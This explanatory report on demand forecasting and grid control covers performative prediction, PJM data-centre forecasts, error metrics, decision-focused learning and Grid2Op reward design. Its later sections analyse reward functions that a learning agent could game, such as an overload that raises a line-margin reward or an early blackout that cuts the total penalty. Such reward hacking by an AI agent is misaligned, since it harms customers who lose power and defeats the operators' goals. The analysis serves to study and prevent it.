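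An alternative is to require equal forecast errors for each group, but this can mean making one group's forecast worse. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan, 2026) analyses a seller who estimates how strongly two groups respond to price and then sets a price for each. If the seller already has the best estimate for both groups, it can equalise the errors only by making the more accurate estimate worse. It can either overestimate that group's sensitivity to price, which lowers the group's price, or underestimate it, which raises the price. The result concerns pricing, but a utility under the same rule could likewise comply by forecasting too much or too little demand for one group.

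### Forecasts that change demand

A low forecast can also cause low use. If a council expects few passengers on a route, it runs fewer buses, some passengers give up, and the next year's data seem to confirm the forecast. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave this kind of feedback a general mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In ordinary machine learning, a developer assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. In performative prediction they come from a distribution *D*(*θ*) that depends on the model in use, where *θ* stands for the model's settings. The expected loss is then

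PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

where ℓ is the loss on one data point *z*. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its own use leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the council runs enough buses for a forecast of *f* passengers an hour. Twenty people will ride however poor the service is, and six more will ride for every ten passengers the council plans for, so ridership is 20 + 0.6*f*. If the forecast is 100, 80 people ride. If the council then uses each result as its next forecast, ridership falls to 68, then to about 61, and settles at 50.

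Once the forecast falls to 50, it is exactly right and retraining changes nothing, but a service planned for 100 passengers would carry 80. A forecaster who understood the cycle and wanted only to be accurate would still choose 50, because every other forecast would turn out wrong. To run a better service, the council needs a goal other than accuracy. The decline stops at 50 because ridership responds fairly weakly to the forecast. If the buses added for every ten extra forecast passengers attracted more than ten riders, a small shortfall could grow until the route closed.

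Zhao and Luo argue that bike-sharing has this kind of feedback. Their figures support two parts of the argument, that poorer areas of Manhattan have fewer stations and that choosing sites by predicted demand would keep it that way. They did not track whether having fewer stations then reduces cycling.

The evidence that supply affects use is better for roads, though there the effect is that more supply increases use. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, found that driving in US metropolitan areas rises roughly in proportion to the length of interstate highway lanes. If a government widens a road because of a traffic forecast, the added lanes can therefore help produce the traffic that was forecast.

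### Data centres and inflated forecasts

Forecasts of data-centre demand can instead overstate need. An unbuilt data centre has no metered demand, so planners rely on connection requests. A developer who wants one 500-megawatt site might approach three utilities to see which can connect it first. If each utility reports the request, the forecast rises by 1,500 megawatts.

PJM, the eastern US grid operator, treats double-counting as a practical risk. *Planning*, a chapter of PJM's 2025 annual report, describes a new standard process in which utilities report how likely each large load is to appear, and when. PJM's January 2025 forecast had summer peak demand rising by about 70 gigawatts over 15 years, to 220 gigawatts. The record, set in 2006, is 165 gigawatts.

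PJM uses these forecasts to plan transmission lines and to decide how much generating capacity to buy. In a capacity auction, it pays power stations in advance to be available when demand peaks, and the clearing price generally applies to all the capacity bought. Suppose existing customers need 100 units at $10 each, or $1,000 in total, and a data centre's request for five more units pushes the price to $15. The existing customers' bill rises to $1,500 even if the data centre arrives and pays for its five units, and to $1,575 if it never arrives, because they must then pay for those units too.

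PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of capacity auction costs to data centres, as reported in Howland's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Over the last four auctions, charges related to data centres made up nearly half of the $63.6 billion total. But Howland's *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs so far* (2026) reported in August that data centres accounted for only 9% of total wholesale costs, which had risen 46% to $56.7 billion so far in the year.

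These figures cover real data centres as well as speculative ones, so they don't show how much customers have paid for demand that will never appear. The forecast is also not the only reason for higher prices. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, introducing a September 2026 study, also cites the closure of old power stations and the slow arrival of new ones.

In November, the market monitor and state advocates for electricity customers urged PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast. They argued that going ahead would threaten reliability and could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). But if PJM removes them, it may buy too little capacity for the data centres that do get built. A household in the same region can't raise the forecast by requesting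 heat it needs but can't afford.

### What forecasters say about harm

In *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 forecasting experts from fields such as supply chains, public health and humanitarian aid. They used a Microsoft framework to sort the harms that came up into four types: injury, denial of important services, infringement of human rights, and damage to social and democratic structures.

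Several of the examples resemble the bus route. One interviewee said that forecasting too small a market could deny people a product that might save lives. Another said that hard-to-reach communities may be missing from the data, so that decision-makers overlook them. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues add that an accurate forecast can do harm too. For example, people who believe a forecast of recession and cut their spending may hasten the recession.

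The ten remedies that Rostami-Tabar and colleagues drew from the interviews include publishing a range instead of a single number, auditing forecasts for bias and documenting each model's assumptions. Another is getting feedback from decision-makers and the people affected, because without it forecasters can't know whether a forecast did harm. The interviewees were people who make or study forecasts, not people who had lost a service because of one, so the study is a better guide to the kinds of harm that occur than to how common they are.

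### Adding evidence of need

Recorded use is often the only data planners have, and for some tasks it is the right data. Control-room operators matching supply to demand this evening need to know how much power people will draw, not how much they would draw if they were richer. But the records are misleading when planners use them to decide where to build, whom to help or how much heat a flat should get.

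Estimates of what each household needs can supplement meter readings. England's official measure of fuel poverty uses the cost of the energy a home needs, rather than what its occupants spend. An engineer could do something similar for the block of flats by estimating the heat each flat needs to stay at 18°C and comparing it with the meter reading. If a flat used much less than the estimate, that would be a reason to visit the residents.

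Calculated need is also an imperfect proxy. The English measure counts only households whose income falls below the poverty line after required energy costs and whose homes have a poor efficiency rating. Semple, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Redefining Fuel Poverty*, point out that the official fuel poverty rate fell from about 13% in 2021/22 to 11.4% in 2023, although typical household energy costs almost doubled between 2020 and 2023. They propose a broader test that would include most households that need more than 10% of their income for energy after housing costs, and all those left with too little for an acceptable standard of living.

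Surveys and thermometers can reveal cases that a calculation misses, but Cong and colleagues note that surveys take a long time and that their answers are hard to compare between households. They also warn that a thermostat setting may reflect what people can afford rather than what they find comfortable. Their own method needs only meter data and household incomes, so a utility that has both could look for rationing at little extra cost.

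None of this helps much where there has never been a service, because no demand has been recorded. The council could run a trial bus to the village for six months and count the passengers. The count would still miss anyone who couldn't afford the fare, but it would give the council its first evidence of how many people wanted a bus.

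## How forecasting models are scored, and what the scores leave out

Even where recorded use is the right thing to predict, any forecast of it will have some error. The usual formulas for scoring these errors don't account for who suffers from them, and most treat an error that leaves the grid with too much power the same as one that leaves it with too little.

### Three formulas for error

Let *y*ᵢ be the actual demand in hour *i*, *ŷ*ᵢ the forecast and *n* the number of hours. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors. The root mean square error (RMSE) squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root:

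MAE = (1/*n*) Σ |*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ|

RMSE = √[(1/*n*) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)²]

Squaring gives large errors more weight. Suppose a model is wrong by 1 MW on each of thirty mild nights and by 20 MW on one freezing night. The mild nights add 30 to the sum of absolute errors, and the freezing night adds 20. In the sum of squares, the mild nights still add 30, but the freezing night adds 400.

The formulas also favour different forecasts. A model gets the lowest MAE by predicting the median of the possible outcomes and the lowest RMSE by predicting their mean. Suppose that on evenings with the same input data, demand is 100 MW nine times out of ten and 200 MW otherwise. The best forecast is 100 MW by MAE and 110 MW by RMSE. An operator who relied on either would be unprepared when demand reached 200 MW.

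Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, lets the developer treat the two directions of error differently. The 0.9 quantile of demand is the level that demand stays at or below nine times out of ten. For a quantile *τ*, the loss on one forecast is

*τ*(*y* − *ŷ*) if demand exceeds the forecast, and (1 − *τ*)(*ŷ* − *y*) if it does not

With *τ* = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error. With *τ* = 0.9, each megawatt of under-forecasting counts nine times as much as a megawatt of over-forecasting.

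All three formulas can measure forecast quality, which is how closely forecasts match what happens. Forecast value is the benefit people get from using a forecast to make decisions. *Assessing and Comparing Short Term Load Forecasting Performance* (Koponen, Ikäheimo and colleagues, 2020) points out that value is harder to measure because it depends on the user and the problem.

### When a shortfall costs more than a surplus

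Suppose demand is equally likely to be 80, 90, 100, 110 or 120 MW, and an operator prepares exactly the forecast amount of capacity. Each megawatt of shortfall costs 9, because the operator has to buy emergency power or cut customers off, and each megawatt of unused capacity costs 1.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | RMSE | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 12 | 14.1 | 60 |
| 110 MW | 14 | 17.3 | 30 |
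| 120 MW | 20 | 24.5 | 20 |

A forecast of 100 MW is the most accurate by both measures. Its five possible errors are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 20 MW, which average 12 MW. But the two surpluses cost 20 and 10, while the two shortfalls cost 90 and 180, so the average cost is 300/5 = 60. A forecast of 120 MW is too high in four of the five cases, and its average error is 20 MW. But it never leaves a shortfall, so its average cost is a third of that of the 100 MW forecast.

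The operator can find the best forecast by asking whether to prepare one more megawatt. Let *F* be the probability that demand is no higher than the current forecast. The extra megawatt goes unused with probability *F*, which costs 1, and prevents a shortfall with probability 1 − *F*, which saves 9. It is worth preparing as long as 9(1 − *F*) > *F*, or *F* < 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. The operator should therefore plan for the 0.9 quantile. At 110 MW, *F* is only 0.8, so the operator should prepare 120 MW. A developer could get the same answer by training the model on pinball loss with *τ* = 0.9, since that loss is a tenth of the operator's cost.

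Costs on a real grid are less regular. In an example from *Decision-Focused Learning for Future Power System Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), forecasting demand 3% too low costs more than forecasting it 5% too high. Costs can also jump as errors grow, because cheap power stations can cover a small error, but a larger one may require starting up an expensive station. A slightly low forecast can even cost less than a perfect one, because operators have to buy some reserve capacity in advance and a low forecast lets them use reserve they have already paid for. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this saving may make the supply less reliable.

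### Peaks and their timing

Forecasting errors do the most damage when demand is highest. An operator who under-forecasts a peak may act too late to relieve an overloaded cable, and the heat then wastes energy and ages the insulation. Koponen and colleagues cite British figures showing that cutting demand by 1 MWh saves 0.11 MWh of transmission losses at peak load but only 0.024 MWh at 60% of peak load.

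Market costs are also concentrated in a few periods. Koponen and colleagues simulated 200 series of forecast errors for a group of Finnish homes with controllable heating or other loads. The cost over four years depended mostly on errors during a few spikes in the price of balancing power. But with a good forecasting model, the errors cost only €0.53 per home per year. Koponen and colleagues suggest that this kind of pricing gives companies little reason to improve their forecasts and may not reflect what errors cost the power system.

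Averages over all hours hide these differences, and percentage errors can make the problem worse. A 10 MW error is 10% of a 100 MW demand but only 5% of a 200 MW peak. Yet Koponen and colleagues cite a survey of residential forecasts in which the mean absolute percentage error was the most common score.

The usual scores also penalise a forecast twice if it puts a peak in the wrong hour. Suppose demand is 100 MW all day except for a peak of 160 MW at six o'clock. A model that predicts the peak at five is 60 MW too high at five and 60 MW too low at six, so its MAE over the day is 5 MW. A model that predicts 100 MW all day is wrong only at six, by 60 MW, so its MAE is 2.5 MW. The flat forecast also has the better RMSE, although it gives no warning of the peak.

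A forecast that mistimes peak demand may still be useful, depending on the equipment. A power station that runs from five until seven would cover a peak at any time in those two hours, but a battery that empties in an hour could miss it. In *Net Load Error* (2024), Houben, Ajanovic and colleagues therefore propose scoring a forecast by simulating its use. They simulate using the forecast to operate a battery so as to reduce the daily peak, then repeat the simulation with the true demand. The score is the difference in peak charges between the two simulations.

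### Accuracy and profit

Price forecasts allow a more direct comparison between accuracy and value, because a battery owner earns money by charging when power is cheap and selling when it is expensive. Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025), in *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets*, produced 192 forecasts of hourly German prices for 2020–2024. They calculated what two hypothetical batteries would have earned using each forecast. One battery could charge fully in an hour and the other needed three.

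For the faster battery, the rank correlation between forecast accuracy and profit was weak, at about 0.17 for both RMSE and MAE (1 would mean that a more accurate forecast always earned more). For the slower battery, it was 0.35 for RMSE and 0.37 for MAE. Profit correlated much more strongly with how well the forecast reproduced the ups and downs of each day's prices, at 0.80 and 0.89 for the two batteries.

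A battery owner needs to know which hours will be cheap, not the exact price. A forecast that is €10 too high in every hour still identifies the right hours. Maciejowska and colleagues illustrate this with two forecasts that have the same RMSE and MAE, one of which earns €24.68 and the other €0.16.

The best predictor of profit was the price difference between the hours the forecast picked and the hours that were actually cheapest and most expensive. Its correlation with profit was 0.96 for the faster battery, as expected of a measure so close to a calculation of lost profit. For the same battery, the correlation for a similar measure, based on how many hours off the forecast was, fell from 0.75 to 0.1 within a year. Solar power had created a second cheap period around midday, so a forecast could pick noon instead of the middle of the night and lose almost no profit.

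### Training a model on the cost of its decisions

Decision-focused learning means training a forecasting model on the cost of the decisions that follow from its forecasts, instead of on their error. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model produces a forecast *ŷ* from its inputs, using its current settings *θ*.
2. An optimiser solves the decision problem as if *ŷ* were correct. The result is a decision *z*\*(*ŷ*), such as a schedule for a battery.
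3. The training program calculates what this decision costs under the actual conditions *y* and subtracts the cost of the best decision in hindsight. The difference is the regret, *R* = *c*(*z*\*(*ŷ*); *y*) − *c*(*z*\*(*y*); *y*).
4. The program calculates how a small change in each setting would change the regret, and adjusts the settings to reduce it.

The last step uses the chain rule from calculus:

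∂*R*/∂*θ* = ∂*R*/∂*z*\* × ∂*z*\*/∂*ŷ* × ∂*ŷ*/∂*θ*

From right to left, the factors are how much the settings affect the forecast, how much the forecast affects the decision, and how much the decision affects the regret. In the example with five levels of demand, the operator prepares exactly the amount forecast, so the middle factor is 1. Each shortfall pushes the forecast up with a force of 9, and each surplus pushes it down with a force of 1. Between 110 and 120 MW, the average upward push is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and the average downward push is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the forecast keeps rising until it reaches 120.

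The middle factor, the gradient of the decision with respect to the forecast, is a problem when decisions are discrete. Suppose an operator starts a second power station whenever the forecast exceeds 100 MW. Raising the forecast from 95 to 96 MW doesn't change the decision, so the gradient is zero and gives no indication that the forecast should be higher. At 100 MW the decision changes abruptly and the gradient does not exist. A linear program that uses price forecasts has the same problem, because its best solution stays at one corner of the feasible region until prices change enough to move it to another.

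Researchers have several ways around this. They can add a term to the optimization problem that makes the decision change smoothly, or replace the regret with a similar function that has useful gradients. They can add random noise to the forecast and average the resulting costs. A forecast of 96 then crosses the threshold slightly more often than a forecast of 95, so the average cost changes gradually. For some smooth problems, the program can calculate the gradient exactly from the equations that the best decision must satisfy.

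Training is also slow, because the program has to solve an optimisation problem for every example in every round. It is especially slow for unit commitment, the problem of choosing which power stations to switch on. *Value-Oriented Forecast Combinations for Unit Commitment* (2025) proposes learning only how to combine forecasts that the operator already receives, and splitting the training problem into smaller parts.

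### Results for household batteries

Depoortere, Kazmi and Driesen (2026), in *Decision-focused learning for optimal PV-Battery scheduling*, tested the method on 20 Dutch houses with solar panels. They added simulated batteries and hourly electricity prices to three years of meter data. A neural network predicted the next day's solar output, and an optimiser used the prediction to schedule the battery at the lowest cost. The researchers trained one version of the network on squared error, another on regret, and a third on squared error and then regret, which they call a warm start.

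| Forecast | RMSE (% of peak solar output) | Average cost over 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| No battery | – | €499.80 |
| Same as the previous day | 13.8 | €393.10 |
| Trained on squared error | 8.2 | €376.60 |
| Trained on regret | 19.9 | €368.70 |
| Warm start | 13.7 | €358.70 |
| Perfect solar forecast | 0 | €281.40 |

The network trained only on regret made much larger forecasting errors than the one trained for accuracy, but it saved money on average. The saving was statistically significant in only seven of the 20 houses. With the warm start, it was significant in all 20, and the average bill was 4.8% lower than with the most accurate forecast. Depoortere and colleagues report a gain of about 8%, but they measure it as a share of the gap between having no battery and having a perfect forecast.

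Outside winter, the regret-trained forecasts were well below the actual solar output, which makes them unsuitable for estimating how much power the panels will produce. They led the battery to charge earlier in the day, and most of the benefit came in summer. The method also depends on its other inputs. When the researchers made the forecasts of household demand very poor, the network trained only on regret did worse than repeating the previous day's solar output.

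The study covers similar houses in one neighbourhood, and its simulated batteries lose no energy. Depoortere and colleagues list gains from other energy studies that range from about 0.25%, for scheduling power stations using demand forecasts, to about 10%, for running a system with wind power.

### Results for economic dispatch

Unlike the bus forecast, which reduced ridership until it came true, a forecast of electricity demand can make itself wrong. If the operator forecasts high demand for an hour, the day-ahead price for that hour rises and some customers move their use to another time, so demand turns out lower than forecast. A low forecast has the opposite effect.

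Ellinas, Kekatos and Tsaousoglou simulated such a grid in *Decision-Focused Learning under Decision Dependent Uncertainty for Power Systems with Price-Responsive Demand* (2024). They looked for the forecast that led to the lowest final cost, even if it was inaccurate. Because gradients were impractical, they simulated the outcomes of 100 randomly chosen forecasts, fitted a statistical model to the costs, and used it to choose 20 more forecasts to try.

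Over 15 simulated days of six time slots each, the average cost was 790,896 with the standard forecast and 658,302 with the chosen one, a reduction of 17%. An operator who knew exactly how customers would respond could have cut this to 601,124. On the day that Ellinas and colleagues examined in detail, the chosen forecast led the operator to switch on more but smaller power stations, which could adjust more easily when demand changed. The savings shrank when the researchers planned for more time slots at once, perhaps because the search became harder.

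Deliberately biased forecasts are not new. Ellinas and colleagues note that system operators already adjust their forecasts by hand for similar reasons.

### Whose costs the model learns

A forecast's value depends on whose costs are counted, because a forecast that saves one party money can cost another more. Suppose that in the example with five levels of demand, the operator pays only 3 of the 9 that each megawatt of shortfall costs, and the customers who lose power bear the other 6. A model trained on the operator's costs would forecast the 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 quantile of demand, which is 110 MW instead of 120. The operator's expected cost would fall from 20 to 18, but the customers' would rise from 0 to 12.

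The dispatch simulation has a similar gap. Ellinas and colleagues count the cost of generation and add a penalty of 10,000 for each unit of power that customers wanted and did not receive, a money value known as the value of lost load. They set the same penalty for each unit of wasted renewable power, so the search treats leaving a household without electricity as no worse than wasting the same amount of wind power. Their model of customers includes the inconvenience of shifting demand, but the cost that the search minimises does not. A forecast could therefore score well by raising prices when people badly want to cook or heat their homes.

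Forecasting models trained to reduce households' costs can be less accurate. Depoortere and colleagues warn that running batteries on less accurate forecasts might make it harder for the grid operator to predict how much electricity homes will draw and supply, but they did not study this effect.

Even users within the same industry may disagree. The owner of several wind farms may forecast their total output while each farm makes its own forecast. If the farms' figures don't add up to the owner's, someone has to adjust them. Wen and Pinson (2025), in *Value-oriented forecast reconciliation for renewables in electricity markets*, argue that adjusting them without considering each party's costs can produce unfair outcomes, and propose a method that accounts for the forecast's value to every party. Maciejowska and colleagues argue that when a company buys one forecast for its generation, trading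 and risk departments, the departments' costs differ too much for a single cost function to suit them all.

Hirsch and Ziel (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies*, accept that training a forecasting model for one decision makes most sense when that decision will stay the same. If uses change, they see a strong case for a general-purpose forecast that gives probabilities for the whole range of outcomes. An operator for whom forecasting too low costs nine times as much as forecasting too high can then use the 0.9 quantile, and one for whom it costs three times as much can use the 0.75 quantile of the same forecast. But the operator still decides which quantile to prepare for, so publishing the full range does not by itself protect households.

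### Rewarding forecasters for value

Scoring by value can also give forecasters a reason to misreport what they expect. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters cannot expect to improve their score by reporting anything other than the probabilities they believe. Hirsch and Ziel show that a popular way of ranking price forecasts by battery profit is not proper.

In that test, a simulated trader with a battery offers to buy power up to a high quantile of the forecast price and to sell it down to a low quantile. The battery trades only if the market accepts both orders. If each order has an independent 90% chance, the battery trades 81% of the time. A forecaster who exaggerates the uncertainty raises the buying limit and lowers the selling limit. If this raises each chance to 95%, the battery trades about 90% of the time. The additional trades may earn less on average, but if they are still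 profitable, the exaggerated forecast scores higher than the honest one.

Hirsch and Ziel also tested seven models on German prices, using a method that accounts for the full range of outcomes. When they set the optimiser to be very cautious about losses, the model that earned the most gave poor estimates of how bad a day's trading could be, which a ranking by profit alone would not have shown.

The problem becomes more serious when forecasters are paid according to value. Grid operators increasingly depend on forecasts from outside companies, such as aggregators, which manage charging for many electric cars. One proposal is to pay each company its Shapley value, which is the amount its forecast reduces costs when added to those already included, averaged over every order in which the forecasts could be added.

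Churkin, Pinson and colleagues (2026) found that this method can reward less accurate forecasts more than precise ones and charge some companies for taking part. In *ForecastVal-E*, the software for the project, Churkin describes a test with three aggregators on a small simulated network. Each aggregator's cars drew 0.20 MW, and the aggregators' forecasts varied between 0.15 and 0.25 MW across 1,000 scenarios. One aggregator could raise its payments by systematically overstating its demand, while the other two sometimes had to pay penalties even when their forecasts were accurate.

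The difference comes from where the cars are charging, which has nothing to do with the forecaster's skill. When demand is high, the operator has to run a local generator to keep the voltage within limits. Turning the generator on or off can require expensive last-minute changes, so a forecast is worth more in places where it helps the operator avoid them.

Churkin and colleagues suggest basing part of the payment on accuracy. In their simulation, location still strongly influenced payments when accuracy determined 30% of the total. Basing payments entirely on accuracy removed the penalties and made the same error earn the same payment everywhere, but payments no longer reflected how much money each forecast saved. They recommend balancing accuracy and savings.

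Another approach keeps payment by value but changes the market's rules. *Truthful Production Uncertainty in Electricity Markets* (2026) proposes that electricity producers first report the range of output they expect and later report what they produced. The market then pays them according to their effect on the system's total cost, using a formula designed to make honest reporting their best strategy. The formula does not prevent producers from colluding, and to calculate the payments, the operator has to solve the dispatch problem again for each producer.

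## Goals given to automated grid controllers

A program or an engineer uses a forecast to decide which power stations run and which switches open. The formulas for these decisions mostly describe equipment, and they represent customers as an amount of power that the grid has to deliver.

### The standard dispatch problem

When a program for economic dispatch must also respect the limits of the network, engineers call the problem optimal power flow. In its simplest form, the program chooses the output *p*ᵢ of each power station to

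minimise Σ *c*ᵢ*p*ᵢ subject to Σ *p*ᵢ = Σ *d*ⱼ and |*f*ₖ| ≤ *F*ₖ for every line *k*

where *c*ᵢ is the cost of a unit of power from station *i*, *d*ⱼ is the demand at place *j*, *f*ₖ is the flow on line *k* and *F*ₖ is the most that line can safely carry. The objective is the total cost of generation. The constraints require supply to equal demand and keep each line within its limit. Each station also has a minimum and a maximum output.

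Suppose a city in the south needs 100 MW. A northern power station charges £20 per megawatt-hour and a southern one charges £80, but the line from the north can carry only 60 MW. The program takes 60 MW from the north and 40 MW from the south, at a cost of £1,200 + £3,200 = £4,400 an hour. Without the line limit, the cost would be £2,000.

Demand enters this formula as a fixed number, so the program has no information about who uses the power, whether they are using less than they need, or how they will share the £4,400. The formula also omits pollution and wear on switches unless someone adds a penalty for them. If the stations cannot meet demand, the problem has no solution. Engineers therefore often add a penalty for unserved energy, like the 10,000 per unit in Ellinas and colleagues' simulation, and its size determines how readily the program cuts people off.

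Many programs also ignore voltage and reactive power because they use a linear approximation of the physics that is quick to solve. Reactive power is energy that moves back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Supplying it raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A fuller version of optimal power flow includes voltage and reactive power, but its equations are nonlinear and harder to solve.

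Switches make the problem harder still, because each combination of open and closed switches creates a different network. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) reports that existing optimisation methods handle this poorly on large grids, which is one reason researchers have turned to learned control.

### Learning to rearrange a grid

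In 2019 the French grid operator RTE launched Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions in which programs called agents operate a simulated grid. RTE's simulator, Grid2Op, advances in five-minute steps. At each step it can give the agent the load on every line, the output of each generator, the demand at each connection point, the grid's current layout and any planned maintenance. A line's load, written *ρ*, is its flow divided by its limit.

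The agent can disconnect or reconnect a line, or rearrange a substation. Each simulated substation has two busbars, which are conductors that join lines, generators and customers' supplies. If four lines meet on one busbar, power can pass between any of them. Moving two lines to the other busbar splits the substation and forces power to take other routes. A single substation in the larger grids can have more than 65,000 arrangements. By default, an agent can change only one substation and one line per step, and must then wait before changing them again. Some competitions also let it adjust the output of power stations, limit wind and solar output, or use batteries.

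A run, called an episode, ends early if any customer or generator loses its connection or the grid splits. Overloads can cause this. Under the default settings, a line disconnects after more than three consecutive steps above its limit, or at once if its load exceeds 150% of that limit. Its flow then moves to other lines and may overload them. The simulator handles voltage and the balance of supply and demand, so the agent gets no practice at controlling either.

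The first competition used a grid with 14 substations, and later ones went up to 118. From 2020, an opponent program disconnected lines without warning. Since 2020 the organisers have based the score on the cost of running the grid, including any blackout. The 2021 competition also gave points for alerting a human operator in time, and the 2022 one penalised the use of fossil fuels. An agent that never acts scores zero. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero, 2025) points out that this is harder to beat than it may seem, because leaving the grid alone is often the right choice.

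Methods without learning have sometimes done better than learned agents. The teams that placed second and third in the 2022 competition simulated many actions to find one that relieved the most heavily loaded line, and used no learned agent.

### What the published rewards measure

Competitors usually train their agents on a reward function of their own design, which need not match the competition's score. Van der Sar and colleagues collected these functions, and most of them combine a few basic measures:

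| Measure | Reward at each step | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Line margins | Sum of 1 − *ρ*² over all lines, counting any *ρ* above 1 as 1 | Lightly and evenly loaded lines |
| Busiest line | 2 − *ρ* if its load is below 95%, otherwise 2 − 2*ρ* | Spare room on the busiest line |
| Overloads and lost lines | e^(−*u* − 0.5*n*), where *u* grows with overloading and *n* is the number of disconnected lines | No heavily loaded or missing lines |
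| Losses | Demand ÷ generation − 0.9 | Less energy lost as heat |
| Usual layout | Higher when the grid is closer to its normal arrangement | Few lasting changes |
| Survival | 1 if the grid is still running, 0 if it has failed | A longer run |

The line-margin reward can increase when an agent overloads a line. If one line is at 100% of capacity and another is at 50%, the reward is 0 + 0.75 = 0.75. If the agent changes these loads to 130% and 40%, the first line is overloaded, but the reward rises to 0 + 0.84 = 0.84. A disconnected line also earns the full point because it carries no load. One 2020 team added a penalty of 50 times each line's excess load, which would subtract 15 points in the second case.

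Another 2020 team combined four measures, with weights of 200 for avoiding overloads, 30 for the cost of redispatch and losses, 20 for staying near the usual layout, and 3 for spare line capacity. Control-room engineers prefer the usual layout in normal conditions, but the formula gives a confusing change the same score on this measure as a harmless one of the same size.

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) worked with grid operators to design *RL2Grid*, a set of standard test tasks. The goal in these tasks is a weighted sum of survival, overloads and economic cost. For tasks that involve switching, they gave survival a weight of 0.1 and the other two 0.3 each. They tried several values and kept those that trained the best-performing agents.

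### When crashing early pays

Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues warn that a mostly negative reward can teach an agent to cause blackouts. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step for operating costs and 50 points for a blackout. It loses 8,064 points if it runs the grid for four weeks, or 8,064 steps. If it causes a blackout on the first step, it loses only about 51, because the blackout ends the episode.

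Whether the agent learns to do this also depends on how much it discounts the future. Most reinforcement learners multiply each later reward by a factor *γ* for every step of delay, so losing 1 point per step forever is equivalent to losing 1/(1 − *γ*) points today. With *γ* = 0.99, the total is 100, and a 50-point blackout is still the smaller loss. With *γ* = 0.9, the value that Marchesini and colleagues used, the total is only 10, so the agent does better to keep the grid running. But that agent is short-sighted, because it counts a reward an hour away at only 28% of its value.

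A larger penalty for blackouts would also help, and some teams deducted 300 points. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues instead made the reward for each valid step positive. The price of electricity cancels out of their formula, leaving demand divided by generation. If the grid loses 2% of its power as heat, each step earns 0.98. Cutting the losses to 1% adds only 0.01 per step, while a blackout loses the reward for every later step, so the agent has far more to gain from avoiding blackouts than from reducing losses. The researchers tested this reward on a simulated grid with five substations.

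### A pass-or-fail reward

*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, August 2026) compared six reward functions on a 14-substation grid. The agent was modelled on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. When a line's load reached 98% of capacity, the agent simulated many sequences of switching actions before choosing one. Each test scenario lasted up to 8,064 steps.

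| Reward | Average steps survived |
|---|---|
| No agent (the layout never changes) | 847 |
| Weighted sum of four measures | 4,484 |
| Losses | 6,705 |
| Overloads and lost lines | 7,486 |
| Survival only | 7,937 |

Agents trained with the pass-or-fail reward kept the grid running for 98.43% of the maximum time. The figure for each version is its peak during training, averaged over four runs, so it somewhat overstates performance. The agents with the loss reward also trained more slowly and did not complete the planned number of steps.

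Zetto and colleagues argue that detailed rewards misdirect the search. For example, one of the six rewards starts at 2 minus the load of the busiest line, then subtracts a penalty of up to 5 points as that load rises. At 92% load the penalty is 2 points, so the reward is 1.08 − 2 = −0.92, apart from a small bonus for doing nothing. A search that avoids such penalties may discard a sequence of switches that strains a line for ten minutes and then saves the grid.

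The result also has a simpler explanation. The researchers judged the agents by how long they survived, and the search chose the action that led to the longest survival. The pass-or-fail reward matched both criteria exactly, while the other rewards also counted things that the test did not. The experiment is good evidence that extra terms can shorten survival, but it did not measure whether those terms were worth having for their own sake.

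An average of 98.43% is also compatible with a serious risk of blackouts. If one four-week scenario in 30 ended in a blackout halfway through, the average would be about 98.3%. A real grid with that record would have a total blackout roughly every two years.

### Adding operators' limits

RL2Grid covers larger grids and longer episodes than most earlier work, and its results are much less encouraging. Its designers include staff of RTE, the German operator 50Hertz and Britain's grid operator. PPO, a standard learning method, kept the 14-substation grid running for 74% of a month. Adding a rule to do nothing while every line was below 95% of its capacity raised this to 99%. But on the grids with 36 and 118 substations, no agent in the main results averaged more than 29%, or about eight days, even though the researchers had narrowed each agent's choices to 50 promising actions.

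The same researchers turned two of the operators' concerns into constraints. One counts the steps in which demand goes unmet or part of the grid becomes isolated. The other counts overloaded lines and lines that disconnect because of overloads. The learning method then maximises

reward − *λ*(*V* − *τ*)

where *V* is the expected number of violations, *τ* is the number allowed and *λ* is a penalty that rises while violations exceed the allowance and falls when they don't. In training, such a limit works less like a firm minimum of 18°C in the block of flats than like a charge per degree that keeps changing.

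The constrained agents failed to control even the smallest grid effectively. They often exceeded the allowances there, and they overloaded lines more severely than agents trained without constraints. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constraints made the task too hard to learn. They tried only one constrained method, so another might do better, but the result shows that including a limit in an agent's training does not ensure that the agent will stay within it.

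All these tests differ greatly from real operation. Marchesini and colleagues note that real grids have hundreds or thousands of connection points and that the simulator's data are synthetic. Operators must also maintain N-1 security, whereas the simulated opponent only disconnects a few lines at random. Operators do everything they can to prevent overheating instead of waiting for a line to disconnect, and they cannot connect every piece of equipment to every busbar.

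### Where customers appear

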